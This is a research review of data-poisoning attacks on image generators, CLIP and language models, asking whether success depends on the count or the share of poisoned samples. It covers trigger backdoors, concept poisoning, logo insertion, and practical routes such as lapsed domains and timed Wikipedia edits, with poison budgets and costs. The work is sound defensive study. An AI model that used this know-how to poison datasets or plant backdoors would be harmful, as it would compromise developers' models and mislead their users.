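# Does data poisoning depend on the number of poisoned samples or on their share of the training set?

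## Counting poison by number and by share

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds examples to a machine-learning model's training set to teach the model behaviour its developers did not intend. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses the term for any adversarial attack during the training stage and dates the first known one to 2006, against software that writes detection signatures for computer worms. Outside laboratories, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016, and at about the same time spammers sent Gmail millions of emails to try to mistrain its filter.

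Models that generate text or images now train on very large datasets. This size helps protect them from poisoning if an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, because a larger dataset then requires more poisoned examples. If a fixed number of examples is enough, growth gives no such protection. It may even help the attacker, since a larger dataset draws on more sources where someone can insert poisoned examples. Which assumption holds depends a good deal on what the attacker is trying to change.

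### How outsiders reach the training data

A poison sample is a training example that an attacker has placed to change what the model learns. It may be a document, a conversation, or an image with its caption. An attacker can get one into a large dataset without breaking into the developer's systems, because developers collect most of their data from the public web and nobody can read billions of samples by hand. Anthropic, for example, lists personal websites and blog posts among the sources its Claude models learn from.

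*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two weaknesses that let an attacker poison a dataset without having to hope that a crawler finds the material. The first affects image datasets that are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, from which each user downloads the pictures later. Some of the domain names lapse, and whoever buys one decides what later users receive from it. The researchers put the price of controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, at $60. The second weakness is that Wikipedia publishes snapshots on a predictable schedule, so a malicious edit made just before a snapshot survives there even if moderators revert it minutes later. Six of the ten datasets in the study have since adopted the integrity checks that the researchers recommended.

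Poisoned data can enter at different stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns from scratch on a vast, mostly unchecked collection of data; a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Pretraining the first version of the image generator Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000, according to *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023). Because of this expense, developers often prefer continued training, in which they update an existing model on newly collected data. Fine-tuning uses a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset to teach a particular behaviour, such as following instructions or refusing dangerous requests. Outsiders have less access to this dataset, but *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that outside contractors often supply the data and that an attacker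 could be among them. Defenders can also use clean fine-tuning, further training on a small trusted dataset, to remove a planted behaviour or restore a damaged one.

### What to divide by

The poison count is the number of poison samples in the training set. The poison fraction is that count divided by the total number of samples in the training set. The concept share is the number of poison samples about one concept, such as "dog", divided by the number of clean samples related to that concept.

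These measures can give very different impressions of the same attack. In an early experiment, Shan and colleagues added 500 mislabelled images to a training set of one million captioned pictures, in which the average target concept had 2,260 related clean samples. The poison fraction was 0.05% of samples, but the concept share was 22%. Reporting only the fraction would make the attack seem far more efficient than reporting only the concept share.

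The share of poison also depends on whether it is measured in documents or tokens. A poison document twice as long as the average clean one takes up twice as large a share of the tokens as of the documents. Counting documents has a related weakness, since, as Anthropic points out, an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page bigger. In continued training, the share also depends on whether the denominator includes the earlier training data. Shan and colleagues took image generators already trained on some 600 million images and trained them on 100,000 new ones. In that update, 500 poison samples would make up 0.5% of the new data, but less than 0.0001% of all the images the model has seen.

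### What the attacker wants

Concept poisoning corrupts what a model produces for an ordinary word it already knows, so that an image generator draws a cat for anyone who asks for a dog. The poisoned images have to outweigh the effect of the clean images of dogs, which is why the concept share matters here. NIST describes a similar attack on classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories), which targets a whole subpopulation of similar inputs and needs a number of poison samples proportional to the size of that subpopulation. A similar attack works on language models. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted dialogues that favoured one brand of printer over another, or claimed that California is larger than Texas, and the resulting models showed the same bias when the question was worded in new ways.

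A trigger backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, usually a rare string. Pretraining studies most often measure whether the model writes gibberish after the trigger and normal prose otherwise. Zhang and colleagues found that without the trigger, their backdoored models were indistinguishable from clean ones on this measure, so ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor. Clean data rarely contain the trigger, so they give the model few examples of normal text following it.

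Whole-model degradation lowers quality on all inputs. NIST calls it availability poisoning and notes that the simplest version, mislabeling training examples, may require poisoning a large percentage of the training set. Availability poisoning is also the easiest attack to notice because it lowers standard performance scores.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this last kind of damage in language models. They paired each poisoned model with a clean twin that had the same architecture, training schedule and number of training tokens, then compared the perplexity of the two on clean text, perplexity being a score that rises as a model predicts text less well. The relative increase Δ roughly followed a power law,

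Δ ≈ C ε^a,

where ε is the poison fraction in tokens, C is a constant and a is an exponent fitted to the runs. If the training objective varies smoothly around a well-defined clean optimum, they prove, a should generally equal 2, and a tenfold cut in the fraction would then cut the damage a hundredfold. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it drifted with model size and with the length of training, so the fraction alone does not settle how much harm is done. Still, this is a graded kind of damage, with no visible point at which the attack switches on. Halder and colleagues note that they used larger poison fractions than backdoor studies do, precisely because they were after overall quality.

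These goals overlap a little. Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts in one image generator, using 100 samples for each, and the model's images got worse even for prompts they hadn't targeted.

### Where the percentages came from

According to Shan and colleagues, the older literature on classifiers suggests that a backdoor requires poisoning more than 5% of the training data and an indiscriminate attack more than 20%. They also cite a backdoor in a diffusion model (a type of image generator that works by removing noise step by step) that required poisoning half the dataset. In a training set of hundreds of millions of images, even 1% would be millions of poison samples, so people understandably thought the large generators were safe.

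The reported percentages varied widely, though. Carlini and colleagues point to attacks on uncurated datasets that worked at 0.001%, one twenty-thousandth of 20%. Much of that spread comes from differences between the attacks and the models, but such wide variation makes it unlikely that one fixed percentage applies to all of them.

Percentages probably took hold because they caused no problems at first. Classifier researchers worked on benchmark datasets of fixed size. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, has 50,000 training images, so 500 poison samples are always 1% of it. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues called the percentage "the standard budget measure" but thought it useless for comparing attacks.

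Language-model research inherited the habit of measuring poison as a share of the training data. Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, or a billion tokens in every trillion. They based this figure on how much poison an attacker could supply, rather than how much an attack needs. Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of the pretraining data of the open model OLMo, so an attacker could alter about 0.27% of that data. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the dose for their gibberish backdoor, it still worked at 0.001%, a hundredth of the original budget.

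Papers still report the amount of poison as a share of the training set. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a study of attacks on models that reason step by step, reports an attack success rate that rises from zero to over 80% at 2% poisoning. This rate is the percentage of test outputs that show the attacker's intended behaviour.

### Two predictions for a growing dataset

For a large language model, the attacker's task is very different if success depends on the share of poisoned data rather than the number of poisoned samples. Under the Chinchilla rule of thumb, named after a model, training makes the best use of computing power at about 20 tokens per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). Data then grow in proportion to model size, and a Chinchilla-optimal model with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion tokens. If the attacker had to poison 0.1% of that data, they would need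 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents at the 1,680-token average of the poison documents used by Souly and colleagues.

Souly and colleagues planted a gibberish backdoor in such a model with 250. Those documents hold 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. The same arithmetic for all four of their model sizes shows the two measures pulling apart:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed at 0.1% of tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens |
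|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

If the largest dataset grew tenfold, to 2.6 trillion tokens, an attack that needs a fixed fraction of the data would require ten times as many poisoned documents, about 1.55 million. Adding clean data would then dilute the poison and make the attack harder. But if the attack needs a fixed count, 250 documents would still suffice, even though they would make up only 0.000016% of the data.

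Both predictions are cases of one formula, k ∝ N^β, where k is the number of poisoned samples an attack needs and N is the size of the dataset. β is 1 if the attack needs a fixed share of the dataset and 0 if it needs a fixed number of samples. β could also fall between these values. At β = 0.5, a dataset ten times larger would require about three times as many poisoned samples. For concept poisoning, the N that matters may be the number of clean samples about the concept. In that case, adding ten times as many photographs would make "dog" harder to poison only if they included more photographs of dogs.

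Some summaries already apply β = 0 to all data poisoning. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) lists as a key finding that poisoning depends on the absolute number of samples rather than the rate, and cites the 250-document experiment. The survey's claim is broader than the experiment, which planted a trigger backdoor. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the experiment, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours.

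### Why one dataset size cannot settle it

Many poisoning studies cannot show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples or on their share of the training set, because they vary both at once. Suppose a researcher adds 100, 1,000 and then 10,000 poisoned samples to a dataset of one million, and the attack success rate rises. The number of poisoned samples has grown a hundredfold and their share has grown by almost as much, so the results fit both explanations equally well.

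Zhang and colleagues pretrained every model, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens, so the 0.001% poisoning rate at which their backdoor still worked always equals one million tokens. The result is compatible with two rules: that poisoning one part in 100,000 of the data is enough, or that a million poisoned tokens are enough whatever the size of the dataset. *TraceGuard* (2026), a method for filtering poison out of image-and-text data, also varies the poisoning rate at a fixed corpus size. That design is reasonable for testing whether the filter adjusts how much it removes, but it does not show how a larger corpus would affect the attacks.

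Separating the effect of number from the effect of share requires changing the size of the dataset. Schwarzschild and colleagues did this for image classifiers in 2020, holding the poison at 1% while the training set grew. If the share were what mattered, success rates should have stayed level, but they varied, with no consistent trend across attacks. *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) retrained classifiers on 100, 500 and 1,000 examples at matched poison percentages, and its baseline attack always did better on the larger sets. A larger set at the same percentage contains more poison, so this looks like an early sign that the count matters. The evidence is weak because the sets were tiny and the paper's own attack did not always follow the pattern.

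The effect of dataset size is hard to isolate when model size changes with it. A Chinchilla-optimal 13-billion-parameter model sees over twenty times as much clean data as a 600-million-parameter one, but larger models also learn more from each example. If 250 poisoned documents work equally well on both, dilution may have no effect, or the larger model's faster learning may cancel its effect. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained their two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of data, keeping the poison count fixed so that only the amount of clean text differed between those runs.

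## Corrupting a concept an image model already knows

In 2023, Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade, their concept-poisoning attack on image generators, to see how the number of poison samples it needs changes with the number of clean pictures of the target concept. Nightshade became known for needing few samples, but they found that the number grows with the amount of clean data.

### Two sets of pictures under one word

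A diffusion model learns to draw by learning to remove noise. In training, a program adds random noise to a picture, and the model has to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, write the quantity that training minimises as

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²,

where ε is the noise, z_t is the picture (in a compressed form) with noise added up to time t, and ε_θ is the model's prediction. τ(y) is the caption y after a text encoder has turned it into numbers. To draw something new, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes the noise it predicts, so the caption influences every step.

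Suppose that n pictures of dogs carry the caption "dog", and an attacker adds k pictures of cats with the same caption. A squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average over all the training pairs that could have produced the noisy picture. For the caption "dog", that average is

ε* = (n p_dog ε_dog + k p_cat ε_cat) / (n p_dog + k p_cat).

Here ε_dog is the best prediction for a model that has seen only dogs under this caption, and p_dog is how likely a dog picture is to look like z_t after noise is added. ε_cat and p_cat are the same quantities for cats. When the model starts generating a picture, the picture is nearly all noise, so p_dog and p_cat are almost equal and the two predictions are weighted in the ratio n to k. Adding more pictures of bridges or cakes makes no difference, because they do not appear in the formula.

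The formula makes the idealised assumption that the model learns each caption separately and perfectly. Real models carry over what they learn between similar words, because the text encoder gives "dog" and "puppy" similar encodings. Clean pictures of puppies therefore help to protect "dog". Damage spreads in the same way, and *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that poisoning "dog" can also spoil "wolf" and "puppy". Because learning carries over between related concepts, Shan and colleagues counted samples of neighbouring concepts as part of a concept's clean data, and used the distance between text encodings to decide which concepts were neighbours.

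Cross-attention layers in the model link each word of a prompt to regions of the picture. After poisoning, the links for the target word had shifted towards the substitute object.

Most concepts appear in only a small share of a model's training images. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of about 600 million captioned web images, Shan and colleagues found that over 92% of concepts each appear with fewer than 0.04% of the images, or 240,000. They call this concept sparsity. A dataset too large to poison as a whole may therefore contain only a modest number of images for a given concept.

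### Training from scratch on a million pictures

Shan and colleagues ran their million-picture experiment on 121 concepts, training the diffusion model from scratch. They used mismatched pairs, each combining a caption about the target concept with a picture of something else. The attack success rate, measured by an automatic image classifier, was 77% with 500 of these pairs and 92% with 1,000.

A thousand poisoned samples are only 0.1% of the million training samples, but they equal 44% of the average concept's 2,260 clean samples.

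As a rough benchmark, the averaging formula predicts that a perfectly trained model would draw the substitute in k/(n + k) of its pictures, which is 18% for 500 poisons and 31% for 1,000. The measured rates are far higher. Some of the gap may come from how the clean samples are counted, since many of the 2,260 captions contain only a neighbouring word, such as "puppy", while every poison caption is about the target itself. This explanation is a guess. The formula seems to have the right denominator but badly underestimates how strong the poison is.

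To a person, Nightshade's optimized poisons look like ordinary pictures of dogs with correct captions, but the features the model extracts from them resemble those of a cat. About 100 of them had the same effect as roughly 1,000 mismatched pairs, which lowers the concept share to about 4%.

Part of this strength probably comes from consistency. Clean pictures of dogs show different breeds in different places, and each changes the model in a slightly different way, whereas the optimized poisons all push it towards the same result. Jang and colleagues saw something similar when they retried Nightshade for their own purposes. With one fixed picture of a cat as the target, the model drew that same cat whatever else the prompt asked for, even a dog playing in a pool. When they used a variety of cat pictures as targets, the clean data dominated and the poisoning effect faded. They show this with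 example pictures and give no success rates, so it can't be turned into a count. But it suggests that the share an attacker needs depends heavily on how alike the poisons are, so a percentage measured for one kind of poison shouldn't be applied to another.

### Two percent of the concept

The scaling result comes from the same from-scratch setting, with optimized poisons. Shan and colleagues asked how many were needed for a 90% success rate as the number of clean samples related to the concept increased. The answer rose along a straight line, at about

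k₉₀ ≈ 0.02 n,

where n is now the number of related clean samples. In terms of the earlier formula k ∝ N^β, β is 1, provided that N counts the concept's own data. A developer who doubles the clean pictures of dogs also doubles the attacker's work on "dog".

The 2% doesn't quite agree with the paper's other numbers. For the average concept, with 2,260 related samples, it implies about 45 poisons, but 50 poisons gave a success rate of only 70–80%, and reaching the higher rates took about 100. Perhaps the 121 concepts averaged here include some with far more related samples, which 50 poisons barely affect. It seems safest to read the figure as "a few percent" and to trust the linear relationship more than its exact slope.

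The line also covers only one fairly small model and concepts with thousands of clean samples. Nobody seems to have drawn the same line for mismatched captions. If mismatched captions also need a constant share, the 1,000 samples in the from-scratch test would put that share at around 40%, twenty times Nightshade's figure.

The small count is the part of the paper that spread. According to its abstract, fewer than 100 poisons can control a prompt in Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), then the newest model in its series. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* restates the finding as "even tens of samples" being enough to bias what a word means to the model, and correctly explains that many concepts have relatively few images behind them. Without that explanation, the small number is easily mistaken for a constant. Two percent of a thousand clean images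 is 20, but two percent of a million is 20,000. The general rule in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, that the count matters and not the rate, does not hold here.

### Why models with far more clean data still gave way

The tests on pretrained models seem to contradict this. Shan and colleagues also attacked large generators, including SDXL, that had seen about 986,000 clean samples for the average target concept, over 400 times as many as the model trained from scratch. Fewer than 1,000 mismatched pairs were enough to corrupt a concept. At the 44% share that mismatched captions took in the from-scratch test, an attacker would need about 430,000 pairs. At 2%, an attacker would need almost 20,000 optimized poisons.

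The likely explanation is that the models were no longer training on most of those 986,000 clean samples when the poison was added. The researchers took finished models and updated them on just 100,000 new pairs, with the poison mixed in. The average concept made up about 0.16% of the original data (986,000 out of some 600 million), so if the new data had the same mix, only about 160 of the new clean pairs would show that concept. Five hundred poisons would then outnumber them by about three to one. The older pictures had shaped the model's starting point, but they produced no further corrections during the update.

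This is an inference from the dataset sizes, since the paper has no experiment that isolates the cause. The sizes are slightly uncertain because the main text lists the update as 100,000 pairs and an appendix lists it as 50,000, which would leave about 80 clean pairs per concept. The argument works with either figure.

The earlier data still matter. If only the new clean pairs counted, the 2% rule would predict that three optimized poisons could overturn a concept, and nothing in the paper suggests that so few would. The counts used, from around a hundred optimized poisons to several hundred mismatched pairs, are far above three and far below 20,000. A model that has already learned what a dog looks like probably needs some minimum amount of training on the wrong pictures before it changes, whatever else is in the update. If so, the model's earlier learning and the strength of each training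 step set a minimum number of poisons, and the clean data in the update raise the number needed above that minimum.

A researcher could largely settle the question by updating the same pretrained model once on 100,000 pairs and once on a million, with the same number of poisoned samples each time, to see whether the larger update protects the concept. In the larger update, the average concept would have about 1,600 clean pairs, close to the number in the from-scratch case. If the attack's success rate stayed the same, the explanation given here would be doubtful.

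When a company trains a new image generator on all its data at once, every clean picture of a dog helps counteract the poisoned ones. When it instead updates an old model with a small batch of recent images, only the clean dog pictures in that batch do so, along with whatever resistance the old model has. The difficulty of the attack may therefore depend more on the size of the latest update than on the size of the whole collection.

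### What the rule would mean for 600 million images

The 2% line can be extended to a full training run on a dataset the size of LAION-Aesthetic. Shan and colleagues list what share of its images relate to several words that people often use in prompts. Three of them give very different results:

| Concept | Related share of all images | Related clean images | Poisons needed at 2% | Poisons as a share of all images |
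|---|---|---|---|---|
| alien | 0.012% | 72,000 | about 1,400 | 0.0002% |
| dragon | 0.104% | 624,000 | about 12,500 | 0.002% |
| portrait | 3.28% | 19.7 million | about 394,000 | 0.07% |

These are extrapolations, and nobody has tested the rule near this scale. Even "alien", the smallest concept in the table, has over 30 times as many related clean samples as the average concept in the from-scratch experiment, and "portrait" has nearly 9,000 times as many. The required share of poisoned samples could change as the number of clean samples grows. A larger model might learn more from each poisoned sample and need a smaller share, or it might be better at treating odd examples as exceptions and need a larger one.

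If the line does hold, the number of poisoned images an attacker needs varies about 270-fold between "alien" and "portrait", though it is always a tiny percentage of the whole dataset. One person could perhaps make 1,400 pictures, but 394,000 would take an organised campaign. Whether a 600-million-image dataset is safe from concept poisoning therefore depends on which concept the attacker chooses.

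The table also depends on which images count as related. Only 0.17% of the captions contain the word "portrait", while the 3.28% includes every caption that the text encoder places close to it. If only captions containing the word count, the number of related clean images drops to about a million and the number of poisons needed to about 20,000, a nineteenth of the figure in the table. Shan and colleagues used the wider count for their rule. But when a word has so many related captions, it isn't obvious that an image with a distantly related caption should protect the concept as much as one whose caption contains the exact word.

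An attacker can also control many images but very few of any one concept. The lapsed domains that Carlini and colleagues priced at $60 would give a buyer control of 40,000 images, more than three times the number of poisons the table gives for "dragon". But the buyer could change only the pictures, not the captions. If dragons are as common on those domains as elsewhere, only about 40 of the captions would relate to dragons, and the buyer would control 0.01% of the dragon images, the same as their share of the whole dataset. To reach 2%, they would have to find domains where dragons are unusually common, such as a lapsed fantasy-art site, or publish new pictures with their own captions and wait for a crawler to collect them.

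### Newer image models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the 2% measurement on a newer image model. According to *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), poisoning attacks on text-to-image models mostly target fine-tuning. Later studies that use Nightshade for comparison tend to change something other than the clean data. For example, *Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raised the number of poisoned concepts from 50 to 500.

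An obvious reason is that drawing a line like the one from 2023 requires training several models from scratch on different amounts of clean data, which is expensive. Fine-tuning is far cheaper, but it again involves few clean samples, so researchers can learn little from it about pretraining.

Many recent image generators are also trained on captions written by another AI model, which tend to describe more of the picture than the original web text did. A dog in the background that the old caption ignored may now count as a clean sample of "dog". If that is common, the frequencies in the table are too low for newer datasets, and an attacker would need more poisoned samples than the table suggests.

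### A logo that no word calls up

Jang and colleagues studied an attack that doesn't depend on any particular word in the prompt. They blended a small logo into training pictures, for example as a print on a backpack, and left the captions unchanged. A model fine-tuned on these pictures added the logo to new images even though the prompts did not mention it. They got the idea from fine-tuning SDXL on pictures that all contained a certain toy, with captions that never mentioned it. The toy then appeared in every image the model generated, including a campfire scene.

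If an attack aims to put a logo in every picture the model generates, the relevant share is the poison's share of the whole training set, because every clean image is evidence that pictures don't have logos. A clean picture of a bridge counts against this attack, though it would be irrelevant to an attack on "dog". One would therefore expect the logo attack to need a much larger share of the training set.

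The experiments used much larger shares. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL with 25%, 50% and 100% of the pictures poisoned, on two small datasets: 3,000 images from a public Midjourney collection and a set of 78 tarot cards. For each model they generated 100 images from new prompts and measured how often a logo detector found the target. The results below are averages over eight invented logos, with the numbers of poisoned pictures worked out from the shares:

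| Share poisoned | Midjourney: poisoned pictures | Midjourney: logo rate | Tarot: poisoned pictures | Tarot: logo rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 750 | 10.5% | about 20 | 14.3% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 25.6% | 39 | 21.3% |
| 100% | 3,000 | 45.0% | 78 | 39.7% |

The share of poisoned pictures explains these results better than the count. At each share, the Midjourney set contains 38 times as many poisoned pictures as the tarot set, yet the logo rates are close. If the count determined success, the tarot models should have had much lower rates. The comparison wasn't designed to test this, and it isn't clean. The tarot models trained for 50 passes over their data against 20 for the others, and tarot cards look much more alike than the pictures in a general collection. However, the longer training makes up for only a small part of the difference in count. At 25%, the Midjourney model was trained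 on poisoned pictures about 15,000 times in all, and the tarot model about 1,000 times.

The logo rate is also roughly half the share of poisoned pictures in every case. Even when every training picture carries the logo, the model produces it less than half the time. Other models gave lower rates when all of the Midjourney pictures were poisoned, with 27.6% for the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 23.9% for the newer FLUX. Jang and colleagues warn against comparing these rates directly, because the models differ in architecture and image resolution. Nightshade, by contrast, changes most of the generated images when only a few percent of a concept's training pictures are poisoned.

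Jang and colleagues needed far fewer poisoned pictures once they tied the logo to a word. In one version they put it only on pictures of backpacks and then asked the model for backpacks. With 5% of the Midjourney set poisoned, or 150 pictures, the logo appeared in 48.5% of the images, slightly more than when all 3,000 pictures carried it and the prompts could be about anything. With 25% poisoned, the rate was 78.5%, compared with 10.5% when the logo wasn't tied to a word. The model, the dataset and the method of inserting logos were the same, but clean pictures of other things, such as bridges, no longer counteracted the poison because they didn't teach the model about backpacks. Jang and colleagues credit the idea to Nightshade's concept sparsity. The attack was still weak with 1% of the set poisoned, or 30 pictures, when the logo appeared in only 8.5% of the images.

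An attacker could not feasibly poison 25% or more of a web-scale dataset, which would mean at least 150 million of 600 million images. In the paper's scenario, the attacker instead publishes a whole dataset on a sharing site, and other people download it to fine-tune their own models, so the attacker decides how much of it is poison. It is unknown whether a much smaller share could plant a logo during pretraining.

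The logo can also pass from one model to the next. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a second model on unfiltered images generated by a poisoned one, and it also drew the logo. When half of those images contained the logo, the second model behaved much like one trained on a half-poisoned dataset. Based on the Midjourney results, such a model would put the logo in about a quarter of its images, and a third model trained on those images would put it in about a tenth of its own. This projection assumes that the pattern continues and that nobody adds more poisoned images.

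## Planting a trigger in pretraining with a near-constant number of documents

Concept poisoning gets harder as a dataset gains clean pictures of the concept. A trigger backdoor might behave differently, because clean data rarely contain the trigger. Researchers tested this in 2021 on models that match pictures with captions, and in 2025 on language models.

### A small patch in the corner

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) attacked CLIP, a model that learns which captions go with which pictures. CLIP has one network for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves the embeddings of a matching picture and caption closer together. To classify a new picture, a user compares its embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a basketball" and picks the closest caption. The trigger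 was a small checkerboard patch that covered less than 1% of the picture, and the attack aimed to make CLIP assign any picture with the patch to a class the attacker chose.

Measuring this attack's success rate requires training many models, because each one gives only one trial. Carlini and Terzis therefore used a score that needs fewer models for most of their experiments. It measures how much more similar the embeddings of two patched pictures are than those of two unrelated pictures, in standard deviations of the similarity between unrelated pictures. In one backdoored model, the similarity was about 0.1 for unrelated pictures and 0.78 for patched ones, a difference of about five standard deviations.

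They then kept the number of poison samples fixed and varied the training set from 50,000 to three million pairs, training eight models at each size. With 300 poison samples, the score stayed about the same at every size. With 75, the score was equally high for sets of up to a million pairs but fell at two and three million. The attack seems to need enough poison samples to pass some threshold, above which a larger dataset made no visible difference.

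However, the same results would also fit an attack that needs a fixed share of the data. Every successful setting had a poison fraction of at least 0.0075%, and the two weaker ones had 0.00375% or less. Since 300 samples in three million are 0.01%, an attack that needed, say, 0.005% of the data would also have succeeded there. To separate the explanations, a test would need 300 poisoned samples among at least eight million pairs. Carlini and Terzis shrank their dataset because enlarging it would have cost too much.

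Another comparison in the paper even slightly favours the defender. In attacks meant to make the model misclassify one particular picture without any trigger, three poison samples in a collection of three million succeeded 40% of the time, while 15 in a different collection of 15 million succeeded 20% of the time. Five times as many samples at the same share therefore did worse. This is weak evidence, because the two collections differ in more than size and each rate comes from only 32 models.

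Model size had a clearer effect. CLIP models with one million parameters never learned the backdoor, models with five million learned it in some runs, and models with 30 million learned it every time.

### Seventy-two language models

Souly and colleagues pretrained models of four sizes, which gave eight combinations of model size and dataset once the extra runs on half and double the usual amount of data were included. For each combination, they trained models with 100, 250 and 500 poison documents scattered at random through the training text. They used three random seeds for every setting, for a total of 72 models.

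The poison documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger string. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it in a base model, which has only been through pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is harder to study at this stage because a base model will continue a harmful text anyway. The backdoor becomes visible only after further training has taught the model to refuse.

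To measure the gibberish, they took 300 ordinary text excerpts and had the model continue each one with and without the trigger. They then computed the perplexity of the continuations,

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) ),

where T is the number of tokens in the continuation and p is the probability of each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had picked each token evenly from 50 candidates. Where Halder and colleagues scored clean text, the text here is the model's own output, and the attacker wants a high value after the trigger and a normal one otherwise.

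Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text became noticeably worse. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase at the end of training was over 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote normally.

The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens that included 250 poisoned documents, so about a billion tokens of clean text separated one poisoned document from the next. For the 600-million-parameter model, the gap was about 48 million tokens. The larger model learned the backdoor despite the extra clean text.

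### How constant is "near-constant"?

The paper's title says that attacks need a near-constant number of samples, but the experiment directly shows only that the number needed lies between 100 and 250 at every size tested, while the training data grow about 22-fold, from 12 to 260 billion tokens.

The number of poisoned documents this attack needs does not grow in proportion to the training data. If it did, and the smallest model needed more than 100, the largest would need more than 2,100, but 250 were enough.

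Slower growth is still possible. In the formula k ∝ N^β, with N counted in training tokens, the most that k could have grown between the smallest and largest models is from just over 100 to 250, or 2.5-fold. So

β < log 2.5 / log 21.7 ≈ 0.30.

In the runs on half the usual data, the smallest dataset was 6 billion tokens, 43 times smaller than the largest, and the same thresholds held. This lowers the limit on β slightly, to about 0.24.

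Even if the number of poison documents needed grew as the 0.3 power of dataset size, that would offer developers little reassurance. A dataset 100 times larger would require about four times as many, so 250 would become about 1,000, compared with 25,000 under proportional growth.

Success during training gives a finer measurement than the three doses alone. Because the documents were spread evenly, a run with 500 of them had seen about 125 after a quarter of its training. Anthropic published curves of perplexity against the number of poison documents seen so far. The table gives the approximate range in which the sharp rise appears, next to what a fixed share would predict if the smallest model needed 150:

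| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison documents seen at the rise | Prediction for a fixed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 150–250 | 150 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 100–200 | 500 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 100–125 | 1,750 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 100–125 | 3,250 |

If anything, the larger models needed fewer documents. In the 250-document runs, the trigger took hold last in the smallest model, about three-quarters of the way through training, and its final effect was weakest there. The curves suggest that 100 documents nearly worked in the largest models, and that 250 is more than those models needed. These are rough readings, and a model that has seen a given number of poison documents partway through training isn't quite the same as one that has finished training with that number. But they show no sign that the required number rises when the dataset and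 model grow together.

Larger models learn faster, which could be cancelling the effect of dilution, so the runs at a fixed model size are a useful check. In the 600-million-parameter model, the rise came at about 150 to 250 poison documents whether the model trained on half the usual amount of text, the usual amount or double. The rise also came at similar counts in the 500-document and 250-document runs, although the 250-document runs had twice as much clean text between poison documents. Across these runs, the spacing varied eightfold, from 12 million to 96 million tokens per poison document, and the rise stayed in the same range.

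If the number of documents needed had risen from 150 to 250 over that eightfold change, β would be about 0.25. For the 2-billion-parameter model, where the range was 100 to 200, β could be as high as 0.33. So more clean text alone could raise the number needed by a modest amount that the experiment was too coarse to detect, but far less than proportionally.

This would matter most for small models trained on very large amounts of text. Developers often train on well over 20 tokens per parameter because a small model is cheaper to run. Souly and colleagues tested ratios up to 40. Their results provide little evidence about ratios of several hundred, where the dataset would grow without the increase in model size that might offset the dilution.

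### Changing the mixture inside one model

Souly and colleagues also varied the mixture of poisoned and clean data for a single model, Pythia 6.9B. Its developers published checkpoints (copies saved at many points in training), so other researchers can restart its pretraining partway through. The trigger in these experiments made the model continue an English text in German. Unlike in the gibberish attack, the model must still write sensible text after the trigger. The attack success rate was the percentage of triggered outputs that switched language.

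They restarted training at the halfway point and ran it for 300 steps, with poison making up 0.1% to 5% of the samples. Runs had similar success rates after training on the same number of poison samples, whatever the fraction. A run at 0.1% needs fifty times as much data as a run at 5% to reach the same poison count, so these runs cover a wider range of dilution at a fixed model size than the gibberish experiments did.

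Pythia trains on 1,024 samples per step, so the run at 0.1% contained about 300 poison samples in total and the run at 5% about 15,000. The full fiftyfold range of poisoning fractions can therefore be compared only up to about 300 poison samples. Beyond that, only the runs at higher fractions can be compared.

Souly and colleagues also tested whether clean text from earlier in training offers protection. They took checkpoints from after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps and trained each on ten batches containing only poisoned samples, all at the same learning rate, which sets the size of each step. (A batch is the group of samples that the model processes in one step.) The success rate was high after four batches in every case, although the last checkpoint had seen four times as much clean text as the first.

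They fitted a formula to the Pythia results, and it contains no term for the size of the dataset:

success rate ≈ 0.0047^(0.37^b).
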